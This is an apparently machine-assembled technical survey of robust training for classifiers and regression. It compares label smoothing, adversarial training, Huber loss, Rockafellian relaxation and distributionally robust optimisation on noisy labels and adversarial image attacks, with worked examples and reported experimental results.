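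Using the KL divergence as the loss repairs the claim. It equals cross-entropy minus the entropy of the target:

KL(q‖p) = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ − H(q), with H(q) = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ

For a fixed target, H(q) is constant, so the two losses train the same model. When training also chooses q, the entropy term favours spread-out targets and changes which target is best. The common objective averages a fixed loss over examples and has no entropy term, so it needs one to include label relaxation. Hanselle and colleagues already use the KL divergence in their implementation, so the error doesn't affect their experiments. They also note that relaxing numerical labels can produce robust regression losses such as the Huber loss.

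### When smoothing changes only the scale

Least-squares classification fits a linear score to the labels +1 and −1. Smoothing replaces each label y by (1 − α)y, and the objective becomes

mean of ((1 − α)y − w·x)² = (1 − α)² × mean of (y − w·x/(1 − α))²

The right-hand side is the ordinary objective at the weights w/(1 − α), multiplied by a constant. So if w* minimises the ordinary objective, (1 − α)w* minimises the smoothed one, as Hanselle and colleagues show. With α = 0.1, a solution of (2, −1) becomes (1.8, −0.9).

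Smoothing shrinks every score by the same factor, on attacked inputs as well as recorded ones, so no score changes sign for any α below 1. The predicted classes therefore stay the same, and so does robust accuracy under attacks of any size. With more than two classes and an intercept for each, smoothing multiplies all the scores by 1 − α and adds the same constant to each, so the highest score still belongs to the same class.

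Goibert and Dohmatob argue that smoothing makes attacks harder because it brings the gradients of the logits closer together. To first order, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε changes the decision between two classes if ε times the ℓ1 norm of the difference between their gradients is at least the gap between their logits. The printed condition has 1 in place of the gap, so it doesn't show that smoothing also shrinks the gap, or that scaling down the weights shrinks the gap and the gradients by the same factor.

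Cross-entropy leads to pure rescaling in a model that Goibert and Dohmatob use to illustrate the benefits of smoothing, though it doesn't in general. In their example the inputs of the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same variances, so the margin of a linear classifier is Gaussian too. Both the standard smoothed loss and the worst-case one are convex functions of the margin. For a given mean margin, the average of a convex loss is lowest when the margin varies least. The weights that minimize the variance for a given mean have the same direction as those of the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible.

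With unlimited data, smoothing changes only the length of the weight vector. Goibert and Dohmatob report that adversarial label smoothing was more robust than the Bayes classifier on such data. But this gain must come from limited data or incomplete training, because the objective does not produce it.

On other data, smoothing can change the direction of the weights and make a classifier less robust. Consider a linear model without an intercept and two training examples, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. Ordinary gradient training moves the weights towards the direction (1, 0), which maximises the smallest ℓ2 distance to the boundary. With weights in that direction, the examples' ℓ∞ distances to the boundary are 1 and 2.

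With α = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest when both margins are 2.94, which requires weights of (2.94, −2.94). The second weight serves only to reduce the second example's margin, and both distances fall to 0.5. An attack with ε = 0.6 now succeeds on both examples, although it would have failed on both before. Adversarial training with ε = 0.6 would avoid these weights because its loss can approach zero only in directions that withstand the attack.

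### Logit models with uncertain features and labels

Economists use logit models, which are linear classifiers with softmax probabilities, to predict choices such as how people travel. Survey data often contain errors in both the features and the recorded choices. In *Robust Binary and Multinomial Logit Models for Classification with Data Uncertainties*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2024) train these models against the worst case for each kind of error separately.

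With two classes, Mo and colleagues' objective for uncertain features is exact and has the same formula as adversarial training of a linear model. With three or more classes, the change that most helps one wrong class may hurt another. They find the most harmful change for each wrong class separately and combine the results, which gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The bound can be loose. Suppose there is one input, with a recorded value of 0, and the weights are 0 for the recorded class and +1 and −1 for two wrong classes. The ordinary loss is log 3 = 1.099. If the input may change by up to 1, the true worst-case loss is 1.408, but the bound is 1.862 because it is calculated as if the input could move in both directions at once.

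To model uncertain labels, Mo and colleagues assume that at most Γ of the recorded labels are wrong. The adversary switches the labels of the Γ examples with the largest gaps between the recorded class's logit and the lowest logit, which raises the total loss by the sum of those gaps.

Adversarial label smoothing instead gives every example its own limit. Suppose nine examples have a margin of 1 and a tenth has a margin of 5. With α = 0.1 for each example, the worst labels add 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 to the total loss. A shared budget of Γ = 1 allows the same total change to the labels, but the worst labels then add 5. As in the support vector machine, a shared budget leads the adversary to concentrate on a few examples, but here they are the ones that the model classifies most confidently. Mo and colleagues use duality to turn the problem into a single smooth convex one that standard solvers can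 handle.

They tested the models on a Singapore survey of short trips on foot or by bus and on a Swiss survey about trains, cars and a proposed underground maglev line. Each model trained on 1,000 examples. The 1,000 test examples had simulated choices. Each feature had random errors of up to 30% of its average, and about one label in ten was replaced with a randomly drawn choice. The table gives averages over 30 repetitions, using the settings that gave each robust model its highest test accuracy.

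| Survey | Measure | Ordinary logit | Uncertain features | Uncertain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Test accuracy | 87.9% | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| Singapore | Average test loss | 0.358 | 0.289 | 0.307 |
| Swiss | Test accuracy | 54.0% | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| Swiss | Average test loss | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

Choosing the settings by test accuracy overstates the robust models' accuracy, and the standard deviation of accuracy across repetitions was between one and about two percentage points. The gain of 0.3 points from label robustness in the Singapore data is therefore too small to be strong evidence of an improvement. The fall in average loss is clearer. A less confident model has a lower loss when a test label is wrong, even if it predicts the same class as a more confident model.

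Label robustness also shrank the weights but, unlike in least squares, by different factors. With Γ = 3 in the Singapore data, the weight on walking time fell by 28% and the weight on time spent on the bus by 42%.

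## Outlier penalties as the best case over examples

The best-case rule lets training correct or discount suspicious examples before the model fits them. Its simplest instance is a loss function from 1964.

### The Huber loss as a corrected label

Let r = f(x) − y be the prediction error in a regression. Suppose that training may change the label by any amount u, at a price of λ per unit. The loss on the example becomes

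min over u of ½(r − u)² + λ|u|

A small correction lowers the first term at a rate equal to the remaining error and raises the second at the rate λ. Correcting the label therefore pays only while the remaining error is larger than λ. If |r| is at most λ, the label stays as it is and the loss is ½r². If |r| is larger, the correction stops when an error of λ is left, and the loss is

½λ² + λ(|r| − λ) = λ|r| − ½λ²

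These two pieces make up the Huber loss, which is a parabola for small errors and a straight line for large ones. With an error of 3 and a penalty of 1 per unit of label change, the best correction changes the label by 2. The penalty is then 2 and the remaining error adds 0.5, so the loss is 2.5, compared with 4.5 for half the squared error. Okuno (2024), in *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression*, credits Gannaz (2007) with this result for linear regression and extends it to any regression function. The result is an exact equality on the scale of equivalence.

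For the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10, the squared error is smallest at the mean, 4, while the Huber loss with λ = 1 is smallest at 2.5. If the last measurement were 1,000, the mean would rise to 251.5, but the Huber estimate would still be 2.5.

The shape of the penalty on corrections matters as much as its size. With a squared penalty of ½κu², the best correction removes the same fraction of every error, and the loss becomes κ/(1 + κ) times the original. Training then gives the same model as ordinary least squares, however small κ is. With a fixed penalty of c for any correction, the loss is the smaller of ½r² and c, so an example with a large error has no influence on the model. For the four measurements, a fixed penalty of 4.5 gives an estimate of 2, the mean of the first three.

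Okuno describes outlier-resistant regression and adversarial training as roughly converse strategies, and compares them on a single scale. The scale runs from regression with the Huber loss, through ordinary least squares, to linear regression with worst-case inputs. He fitted linear models to 100 simulated datasets of 50 records each, and measured the bias (how far the average fitted model is from the truth) and the variance (how much the fitted models differ between datasets). In general, moving towards the Huber end reduced bias and raised variance, and moving towards the adversarial end did the reverse. When he created outliers by adding 10 to each of 5% of the outcomes, a small step towards the Huber end also cut the variance drastically.

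The Huber end did badly when the true relationship was curved and the model was a straight line. Both bias and variance could then increase, because a large error could equally come from a bad record or from the model having the wrong shape at that point.

### Rockafellian relaxation

Rockafellian relaxation changes the weights of the examples instead of their labels. In the 2024 version by Chen and colleagues, the objective for N examples with losses ℓᵢ is

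minimise over θ and u: Σᵢ (1/N + uᵢ) ℓᵢ(θ) + γ Σᵢ |uᵢ|

The changes uᵢ must add up to zero, and no weight may become negative. For a fixed model, the best u is easy to find. Any weight that leaves an example should go to the example with the lowest loss, ℓ_min. Moving one unit of weight lowers the first term by ℓᵢ − ℓ_min and costs 2γ, since it changes two entries of u. An example therefore loses all its weight if its loss exceeds ℓ_min by more than 2γ, and loses none if the gap is smaller. (Later versions halve the penalty term, so that moving a unit of weight costs γ and the cutoff is ℓ_min + γ.)

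Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4.0, and γ = 1. The cutoff is 2.1, so the last example's weight of 0.25 moves to the first. The weights are now 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the weighted loss is 0.175. The penalty is 0.25 for the weight removed and 0.25 for the weight added, which brings the objective to 0.675, compared with an ordinary average loss of 1.15.

Substituting the best weights back into the objective gives

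(1/N) Σᵢ min(ℓᵢ, ℓ_min + 2γ)

which for the four losses is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 2.1)/4 = 0.675 again. Rockafellian relaxation is thus ordinary training with a cap on each example's loss. It resembles the fixed charge for correcting a label, except that the cap moves with the lowest loss.

The relaxation gives all the spare weight to the easiest example, whereas ideally the good examples would share it equally. This matters less with cross-entropy, because an example with a loss near zero also has a gradient near zero, so extra weight on it hardly changes the updates.

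#### A price or a budget

Distributionally favourable optimisation (DFO) limits how far the weights can move to a fixed radius, instead of penalising the movement. A natural way to measure the distance between weights is total variation, which here is half of Σ|uᵢ|. On the four losses, a radius of 0.25 produces the same weights as γ = 1, and an objective of 0.175. The two methods differ when the data are clean. With losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a radius of 0.25 still removes the last example, while a penalty of γ = 1 leaves all the weights unchanged.

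Other ambiguity sets lead to other classical estimators. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a result by Jiang and Xie for estimating the centre of n numbers. The weights ωᵢ on the squared errors rᵢ² can be any positive numbers whose reciprocals add up to n². The best weights are then proportional to 1/|rᵢ|, and the objective becomes the square of the average absolute error. The median minimises this, so choosing the best-case weights replaces the mean with the median. The weights need not add up to 1, so the set is slightly broader than a set of probability distributions.

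Chen and colleagues relate their method, Rockafellian relaxation, to DFO with the Wasserstein-1 distance. Their version of DFO treats each record's weight as an extra coordinate, so choosing a favourable distribution can mean deleting a record, correcting its label or replacing it with another. They prove that changing the weights alone comes within an error of order 1/N of this best case. The penalty in the proof depends on the model's parameters, whereas γ stays fixed in training. Their conclusion that Rockafellian relaxation is less optimistic than DFO therefore holds only where γ is at least as high as that penalty.

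#### Why the worst case can't repair bad data

*Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations* gives an example in which a few corrupted records lead to the wrong decision. A decision x between 0 and 1 has the loss ξx + ½(1 − x), where ξ is uncertain. The true value of ξ is always 0, so the best choice is x = 1. But if 1% of the records wrongly show ξ = 100, the average loss becomes ½(1 + x), and the best choice appears to be x = 0. A share of 0.01% with ξ = 10,000 has the same effect. The worst-case rule makes the problem worse because it puts even more weight on the corrupted records.

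With the penalty used above and γ = 1, removing the strange records adds 0.02 to the objective. The objective is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 0.02, so relaxation recovers the right decision. But if the strange records are genuine, the expected loss is 1 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = 0, so relaxation chooses the wrong decision for the same data.

The paper calls the effect of relaxation "negative regularization" because the best-case rule subtracts a term from the average loss, whereas a norm penalty would add one. It also proves a convergence result for a penalty on squared weight changes. As the recorded probabilities approach the true ones, the solutions approach those of the true problem if the penalty increases slowly enough. The result concerns corruption that fades away, so it gives little assurance for a dataset in which a fifth of the labels stay wrong.

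### Exponential tilting

The Rockafellian rule keeps an example's weight or removes all of it. Exponential tilting changes the weights smoothly instead, by charging for the KL divergence between the new weights and the old ones. With a temperature τ as the price, the pessimistic and optimistic objectives are

τ log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ)] and −τ log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(−ℓᵢ/τ)]

The first is the highest value of the weighted loss minus τ times the divergence, which the adversary reaches with weights proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ). The second is the lowest value of the weighted loss plus τ times the divergence, reached with weights proportional to exp(−ℓᵢ/τ). Liu, Khan and colleagues used the pessimistic formula to smooth the maximum over changes to one input, whereas here the maximum is over the examples.

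The table compares these objectives at τ = 1 with the Rockafellian one at γ = 1. It also includes a pessimistic counterpart of the Rockafellian rule, in which an adversary moves weight towards high losses under the same penalty.

| Objective | Weight on 0.1 | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0.3 | Weight on 4.0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic tilt | 0.364 | 0.330 | 0.298 | 0.007 | 0.48 |
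| Rockafellian relaxation | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.675 |
| Ordinary average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Pessimistic counterpart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Pessimistic tilt | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.937 | 2.68 |

At a high temperature, both tilts are close to the ordinary average. As the temperature falls, the pessimistic tilt approaches the highest loss and the optimistic tilt approaches the lowest. The optimistic tilt spreads the spare weight over all the easy examples, which is closer to the ideal of sharing it equally, but it never reduces a bad record's weight to exactly zero.

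### Experiments with wrong labels

For a neural network, nobody can minimise over the parameters and the weights together. The method alternates instead:

1. Train for several passes over the data with the current weights.
2. Compute the loss on every example, and from these losses the best changes u*.
3. Move the current changes part of the way to u*, by a fraction μ, and return to step 1.

The algorithm can get stuck. In the decision example above, if training starts at x = 0, every record has a loss of 0.5 and no weight changes. With the weights unchanged, x = 0 is still the best choice, so the algorithm never reaches x = 1.

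The latest version, *Enhancing Learning with Noisy Labels via Rockafellian Relaxation* (Chen, Chern and colleagues, 2026), presents the method as a wrapper around existing ones. The method changes only the weights in the supervised part of a training loss, so it can also wrap methods built for noisy labels. Some of these, such as DivideMix and ProMix, first select examples whose labels look right, and the wrapper may catch wrong labels that this selection missed.

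PaperNotes' summary of *Enhancing Learning with Noisy Labels via Rockafellian Relaxation* gives test accuracies on datasets with naturally occurring label errors. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain small photographs labeled by people, and Clothing1M and Food-101N contain photographs of clothing and food.

| Dataset | Method | Alone | With relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | DivideMix | 92.56% | 94.75% |
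| CIFAR-100N | DivideMix | 71.13% | 73.98% |
| CIFAR-100N | ProMix | 73.79% | 74.19% |
| Clothing1M | Cross-entropy | 68.94% | 71.48% |
| Clothing1M | CC | 75.40% | 75.69% |
| Food-101N | Cross-entropy | 81.67% | 84.21% |

Relaxation adds between two and three points to cross-entropy and DivideMix, but under half a point to ProMix and CC, the stronger methods in the comparisons. It seems to help most when the method it is added to leaves many wrong labels in place.

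In a more controlled test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random wrong ones. They trained a standard network for 180 passes over the data, updating the example weights every 15 passes. They tried three loss functions and averaged five runs for each setting. They gave the method the true error rate, and it set γ to remove that share of the examples.

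| Loss function | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.94% | 86.98% | 81.90% |
| Cross-entropy with relaxation | 92.20% | 90.44% | 88.49% |
| Squared error | 91.83% | 89.43% | 86.34% |
| Squared error with relaxation | 93.04% | 91.43% | 89.95% |
| Absolute error | 92.04% | 83.72% | 88.28% |
| Absolute error with relaxation | 90.10% | 87.82% | 82.98% |

Relaxation improved results with cross-entropy and squared error at every error rate, and it helped more as the share of wrong labels grew. With absolute error, it helped at one error rate and hurt at two, but these results are weak evidence because they varied so much between runs, with standard deviations of up to 6.55 points. Generalised cross-entropy, a loss function designed for wrong labels, reached 91.53%, 89.70% and 89.64%. Squared error with relaxation did better at all three rates, though its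 lead at 30% is smaller than the variation between runs.

Knowing the exact error rate helps considerably, but users rarely know it. When the estimate was five points too high, the method had to remove some correctly labelled examples, and accuracy with squared error fell to 92.55%, 91.29% and 89.43%. These accuracies were still higher than those from training without relaxation, which leaves the wrong labels in.

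A harder test used only the digits 0, 1 and 2 from MNIST. With 60% of the labels wrong, relaxation raised the accuracy of cross-entropy training from 77% to 96%. With 65% wrong, it raised accuracy from 46% to 67%. At that rate, 35% of each digit's images have the right label and about 32.5% have each of the two wrong ones, so the right label is barely the most common. Early-learning regularisation, another method for noisy labels, reached 82% alone and 87% with relaxation. In these tests, relaxation used a fixed γ and no estimate of the error rate.

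### Distributional robustness against robust statistics

DRO and outlier methods are both called robust, but they treat high-loss examples in opposite ways. On the four losses, the pessimistic tilt gives the last example 94% of the weight, and the optimistic tilt gives it less than 1%. DRO therefore trains the model mostly on an error if that example is mislabeled, while an outlier method trains the model to ignore a rare but genuine group if the example belongs to one.

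#### Before training or after it

Blanchet and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing a shift after training from errors already in the data, as Hanselle and colleagues also do. With a later shift, an adversary picks the conditions after the statistician has chosen a model. With existing errors, the adversary acts first, and the statistician can look at the contaminated data and try to correct it. Since the adversary can't respond to the correction, the statistician can be optimistic, which suggests minimising over both the model and the possible clean datasets.

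The argument explains why the two fields use different rules and motivates the best-case rule, but it doesn't prove that the rule works. A repaired dataset with a low loss may still be far from the true one. Blanchet and colleagues give a guarantee for one case, estimating a mean from data in which an adversary has altered a small share of the distribution. A best-case rule then achieves the lowest possible error up to constants, but only if the set of candidate distributions excludes any whose mean depends heavily on a small share of its probability.

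As a training objective, the Huber loss is a best case over label corrections, but its guarantee concerns a worst case, from which Huber derived it. Blanchet and colleagues recount that he considered data that is normally distributed except for a known share, which comes from an unknown symmetric distribution. Among a broad class of estimators, his has the lowest variance in large samples under the most harmful contamination of this kind.

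#### Confidence sets

In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) call the best-case rule "antithetical to a robust formulation" and object that its supporters justify it by its resemblance to classical methods rather than from first principles. They start instead from the set of all true distributions that could plausibly have produced the corrupted data, and look for the smallest set that contains the true distribution with a given confidence.

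Their set allows for two errors. The KL divergence covers the chance variation in a finite sample, and the total-variation distance covers an adversary who can move a share α of the probability anywhere. If nothing is known about the true distribution, this set is the smallest possible, yet it is still very large. It includes distributions that put a share α on the single worst point, so the worst expected loss is at least

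(1 − α) × (average loss) + α × (highest possible loss)

For the four losses with α = 0.1 and a highest possible loss of 10, this comes to 2.035. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst case is infinite for any α above zero.

According to Chan and colleagues, the conflict arises because DRO usually assumes nothing about the true distribution, so an extreme record could always be genuine. But if the true distribution must be normal with a known variance, a record ten standard deviations from all the others is almost certainly an error, and the confidence set shrinks to exclude distributions under which it would be genuine. DRO then stops emphasising extreme losses, although it still uses the worst-case rule.

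They prove this for a class of one-parameter problems that includes estimating the centre of a normal distribution. Their set is never wider than a confidence interval based on Huber's estimator, and it can be narrower. The proof resolves the conflict for distributions of a known shape, but nobody knows the shape of the distribution of photographs. So for image classifiers, whether to raise or lower the weight of a high-loss example still depends on a judgement about which problem is more likely.

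### Protecting against both

A model trained on data with wrong records may also face a shift or an attack later, so several teams have tried to combine protection against both. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, keep the worst-case rule but change the distance. Their version of the Wasserstein distance discards the share ε of the probability that adds most to the distance, then measures the distance for the rest. A few outliers therefore no longer push the true distribution out of the ambiguity set.

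Discarding a share of the data also leaves the adversary free to place that share anywhere, which would make the worst case infinite for many losses. Nietert and colleagues prevent this by admitting only distributions that satisfy an assumption about the clean data, such as a limit on their variance in every direction. With a variance limit of 1 and a loss whose slope is at most 1, the expected loss of the trained model exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

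ρ + √(dε)

where ρ is the Wasserstein radius and d is the number of input dimensions. With 1% of outliers, the second term is 0.32 for ten inputs and 5.5 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The bound improves if the loss depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO has no such protection, and in some simple regressions outliers can make its excess loss as large as the adversary likes.

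Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that outliers in the training data and later distribution shifts should be treated as separate problems. They propose that any method handling both should reduce to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers, and to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift. Many earlier methods fail at least one of these checks, which Li et al. attribute to putting training errors in the same ambiguity set as later shifts.

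Their own method therefore defines the Wasserstein-1 ball around the clean distribution, which is not observed in training. For losses such as the logistic loss, the worst case over this ball is the average loss plus a norm penalty, as in the section on adversarial training. This removes the inner maximum, but the algorithm must still minimise an average over clean data using only contaminated data. Each update of the model needs a weighted average of the inputs, which the algorithm replaces with an estimate that resists outliers. If an adversary has replaced a share ε of the records, the error is at most proportional to √ε, with no separate factor for the number of inputs.

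The guarantee covers linear scores with convex losses of bounded slope. It also assumes that all inputs share one budget of movement, while adversarial training limits each input separately, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to adversarially trained networks.

#### Outlier-robust adversarial training

For neural networks, Chen and colleagues combine adversarial training with Rockafellian relaxation. Each model update uses inputs altered by the fast gradient sign method, and the weights on the training examples change every few passes, as before. The combined formulation takes the worst case over the inputs and the best case over the example weights. The two don't cancel because they change different things.

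The published algorithm trains the model on the worst-case losses but chooses the weights by comparing the losses on the recorded inputs. The combination is therefore a loose one, since a single objective would use the worst-case losses for both.

The experiment used MNIST with up to 30% wrong training labels and a training attack of size 1.0. The table shows test accuracy under attacks of various sizes for adversarial training (AT) and the combination.

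| Test attack | AT, no wrong labels | Combined, no wrong labels | AT, 20% wrong | Combined, 20% wrong | AT, 30% wrong | Combined, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 96% | 58% | 96% | 26% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 93% | 61% | 93% | 20% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 90% | 84% | 90% | 74% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 88% | 90% | 88% | 97% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 86% | 83% | 88% | 83% | 98% | 77% |

On unaltered images and under weak attacks, wrong labels severely hurt the performance of adversarial training, and relaxation prevented most of that loss. With correct labels, relaxation lowered performance by one to three points. Adversarial training also did better without relaxation under the two strongest attacks, at every rate of wrong labels.

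That last result probably comes from the attack revealing the label, not from robustness. With 30% wrong labels, accuracy with adversarial training rises from 26% on unaltered images to 98% under the strongest attack, although an attack should make images harder to classify. The attack uses the label to compute its change to the image, so the change can reveal the label. During training it reveals the recorded label, even a wrong one. A network that learns to use the change can thus fit every training label without learning to recognise digits, and it fails on unaltered images. This explanation fits the whole pattern, but Chen and colleagues did not test it. They also used only a single-step attack, and the printed formula for the test attack omits the sign function, so the attack's actual size is unclear. The experiment is better evidence of protection against wrong labels than against attackers.

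The final weights give more direct evidence that relaxation found the bad records. In the run with 20% wrong labels, 9,286 of the 9,600 mislabelled images lost all or nearly all of their weight, and so did 1,151 of the 38,400 correctly labelled ones. About one in nine of the images removed this way had a correct label. At least 16% of the total weight moved, and nearly all of the moved weight appears to have gone to 25 images.

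## Whether label smoothing can replace or improve adversarial training

Adversarial training is much slower than label smoothing because it repeatedly attacks the training images. Shafahi and colleagues count 80,000 updates of adversarial training with seven attack steps per image as the same amount of computation as 640,000 updates with smoothing. They therefore asked whether smoothing could replace adversarial training. The two methods have different families of solutions in linear models, but smoothing might still make a deep network robust.

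### The gap-ratio estimate

Their argument starts from an estimate of the smallest change that makes a network answer wrongly. Let z_y be the logit of the right class and zⱼ the logit of a wrong class. To first order, a change δ in the input changes each logit by the product of δ and that logit's gradient. The network prefers class j once

z_y + δ·∇z_y < zⱼ + δ·∇zⱼ

or, rearranged,

−δ·(∇z_y − ∇zⱼ) > z_y − zⱼ

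Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the left-hand side of the second line is at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of the difference between the gradients. The smallest successful change therefore has size

ε_L = (z_y − zⱼ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zⱼ‖₁

which is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. With several wrong classes, the one with the lowest ratio counts.

In the running example, the logits are 1 and 0, and their gradients are (2, −1) and (0, 0). The ratio is 1/3, and moving the input from (1, 1) to (2/3, 4/3) brings the score to exactly zero. In a deep network, the estimate is reliable only if the gradients stay roughly constant between the input and the decision boundary.

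Shafahi and colleagues tested the estimate by predicting robust accuracy as the share of images whose ratio exceeds the attack size.

| Network | Attack size | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% |

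The close match in the last row depends on measuring accuracy under a single-step attack. Under a 20-step attack, the same network was 45.84% accurate, about nine points below the estimate. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, the estimate was far too low, even compared with the 93.20% accuracy measured under a 40-step attack. Shafahi and colleagues nonetheless call the estimate a good ballpark approximation on MNIST. The permitted change to each image is almost ten times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, and the gradient at the original image is a poor guide over that distance.

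### The replacement experiments

A network can raise the ratio by enlarging the logit gap or by shrinking the gradient gap. The gradient gap shrinks if the gradients become smaller or if they point in more similar directions, so that a change to the input moves all the logits together. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the logit gap smaller, but robustness still improved because the gradient gap shrank much more. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the smaller logit gap to the network's errors on attacked images, since cross-entropy is lower for less confident predictions when errors are common.

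Because the two gaps shrank together, the researchers suspected a link and tried to reduce the logit gap directly. Label smoothing does this by penalising logit gaps. Logit squeezing instead adds β times the norm of the logits to the loss. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) had proposed logit squeezing in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* as a defence that needs little computation.

Label smoothing alone slightly reduced the estimated robustness. The gradient gap shrank, but the logit gap collapsed too. MNIST networks trained with α = 0.2, 0.75 or 0.95 and no noise all had 0.00% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack.

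Label smoothing worked much better when Gaussian noise was added to the training images. Noise alone, with σ = 0.5, gave about 11% accuracy under the same attack, while the same noise with label smoothing of α = 0.5 gave 79.12%. The best smoothed network reached 83.60% after two million updates, compared with 93.20% for adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that smoothing controls the gradients only near images like those in the training set, and that noise extends this control to attacked images, which lie just outside that region.

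The CIFAR-10 experiments used much heavier smoothing than usual. With α = 0.95 and ten classes, the target gives the recorded class 0.145 and every other class 0.095. The noise had a standard deviation of 20 or 30 brightness levels out of 255, while the attacks could change each value by at most 8 levels. One of the two 20-step attacks in the table is designed to increase the cross-entropy loss, and the other to increase the lead of a wrong class's logit over the right one's.

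| Training | Unaltered images | One step | 20 steps, cross-entropy | 20 steps, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, noise 20 | 92.88% | 75.25% | 43.00% | 41.29% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, noise 30 | 90.70% | 64.77% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Logit squeezing, noise 20 | 92.68% | 76.37% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
| Logit squeezing, noise 30 | 90.49% | 72.08% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 56.22% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

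Shafahi and colleagues summarise these results as about 50% for the methods that need less computation and about 47% for adversarial training. But an attacker can use whichever attack works better, so a network's robust accuracy is at most the lower of its accuracies under the two attacks. By that standard, only logit squeezing does better than adversarial training, which reaches about 46%, while label smoothing with noise reaches about 41%.

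The squeezed network with noise of 30 loses its lead under a longer attack. Its accuracy was 49.86% against nine random restarts but fell to 40.94% against 1,000 attack steps. Shafahi and colleagues concede that it is less robust than the adversarially trained network under such attacks, but emphasise its higher accuracy on unaltered images and under attacks designed for a different network. Under those transferred attacks, smoothing with noise reached 73% and adversarial training 64%.

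On CIFAR-100, logit squeezing reached 30.91% accuracy under 20 attack steps, compared with 17.08% for adversarial training. The comparison is weak because the adversarial training used only two attack steps per image. Under 200 steps, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 26.00%, while the adversarially trained network's stayed near 16.5%.

Goibert and Dohmatob tested smoothing without noise, using several attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On SVHN, a small network trained with worst-case labels and α = 0.4 had 47.0% accuracy under a multi-step attack of size 0.05. Adversarial training gave 41.9% and ordinary training 11.7%. At size 0.2, accuracy was 43.5% with worst-case labels, 1.4% with adversarial training and zero with ordinary training.

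The design of these comparisons also favours smoothing. The adversarial training used three attack steps and a size limit of 0.05, so the larger test attack was four times the size used in training. Goibert and Dohmatob left adversarial training out of the tests on their largest CIFAR-10 network because it took too long. They admit in a footnote that one attack ran for too few iterations on two setups, and that more "would have broken the models". That attack has no fixed size limit, so its success rate depends heavily on how long it runs.

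One of the paper's MNIST results is hard to believe as a measure of robustness. Training with worst-case labels and α = 0.005 changes each label by only half a percentage point, yet accuracy under the multi-step attack was 81.3% at size 0.2 and 81.1% at size 0.4. With pixels between 0 and 1, a change of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, which no network can classify, so accuracy should fall steeply as the allowed change approaches 0.5. More likely, the attack had stopped finding changes that would fool the network.

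### Gradient masking

Accuracy under any attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss harmful changes to an input. This limit can be far too high under gradient masking, when uninformative gradients keep gradient-based attacks from finding nearby misclassified inputs.

Suppose the logit gap at an image is 1. As the input moves towards the boundary, the gap falls by 0.5 per unit for the first 0.05, then by 40 per unit. The gap-ratio estimate, which uses only the initial rate, gives a distance of 2 to the boundary, but the true distance is 0.074. A training method that flattens the loss around the recorded images can therefore raise the estimate without moving the boundary. Masking can also arise because the loss has many small peaks where an attack gets stuck, or because the gradient is so small that it rounds to zero.

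#### Logit squeezing under stronger attacks

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested networks trained with logit squeezing and Gaussian noise. They attacked the networks using PGD with the usual settings, then with more and larger steps, and finally repeated the attack from many random starting points. They limited perturbations to 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

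| Dataset | Training | Usual PGD | More and larger steps | Many restarts as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing with noise | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing with noise | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked much better than adversarial training under the usual attack settings but was worse under the strongest ones. The stronger attack used 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, far more than the nine that Shafahi and colleagues used.

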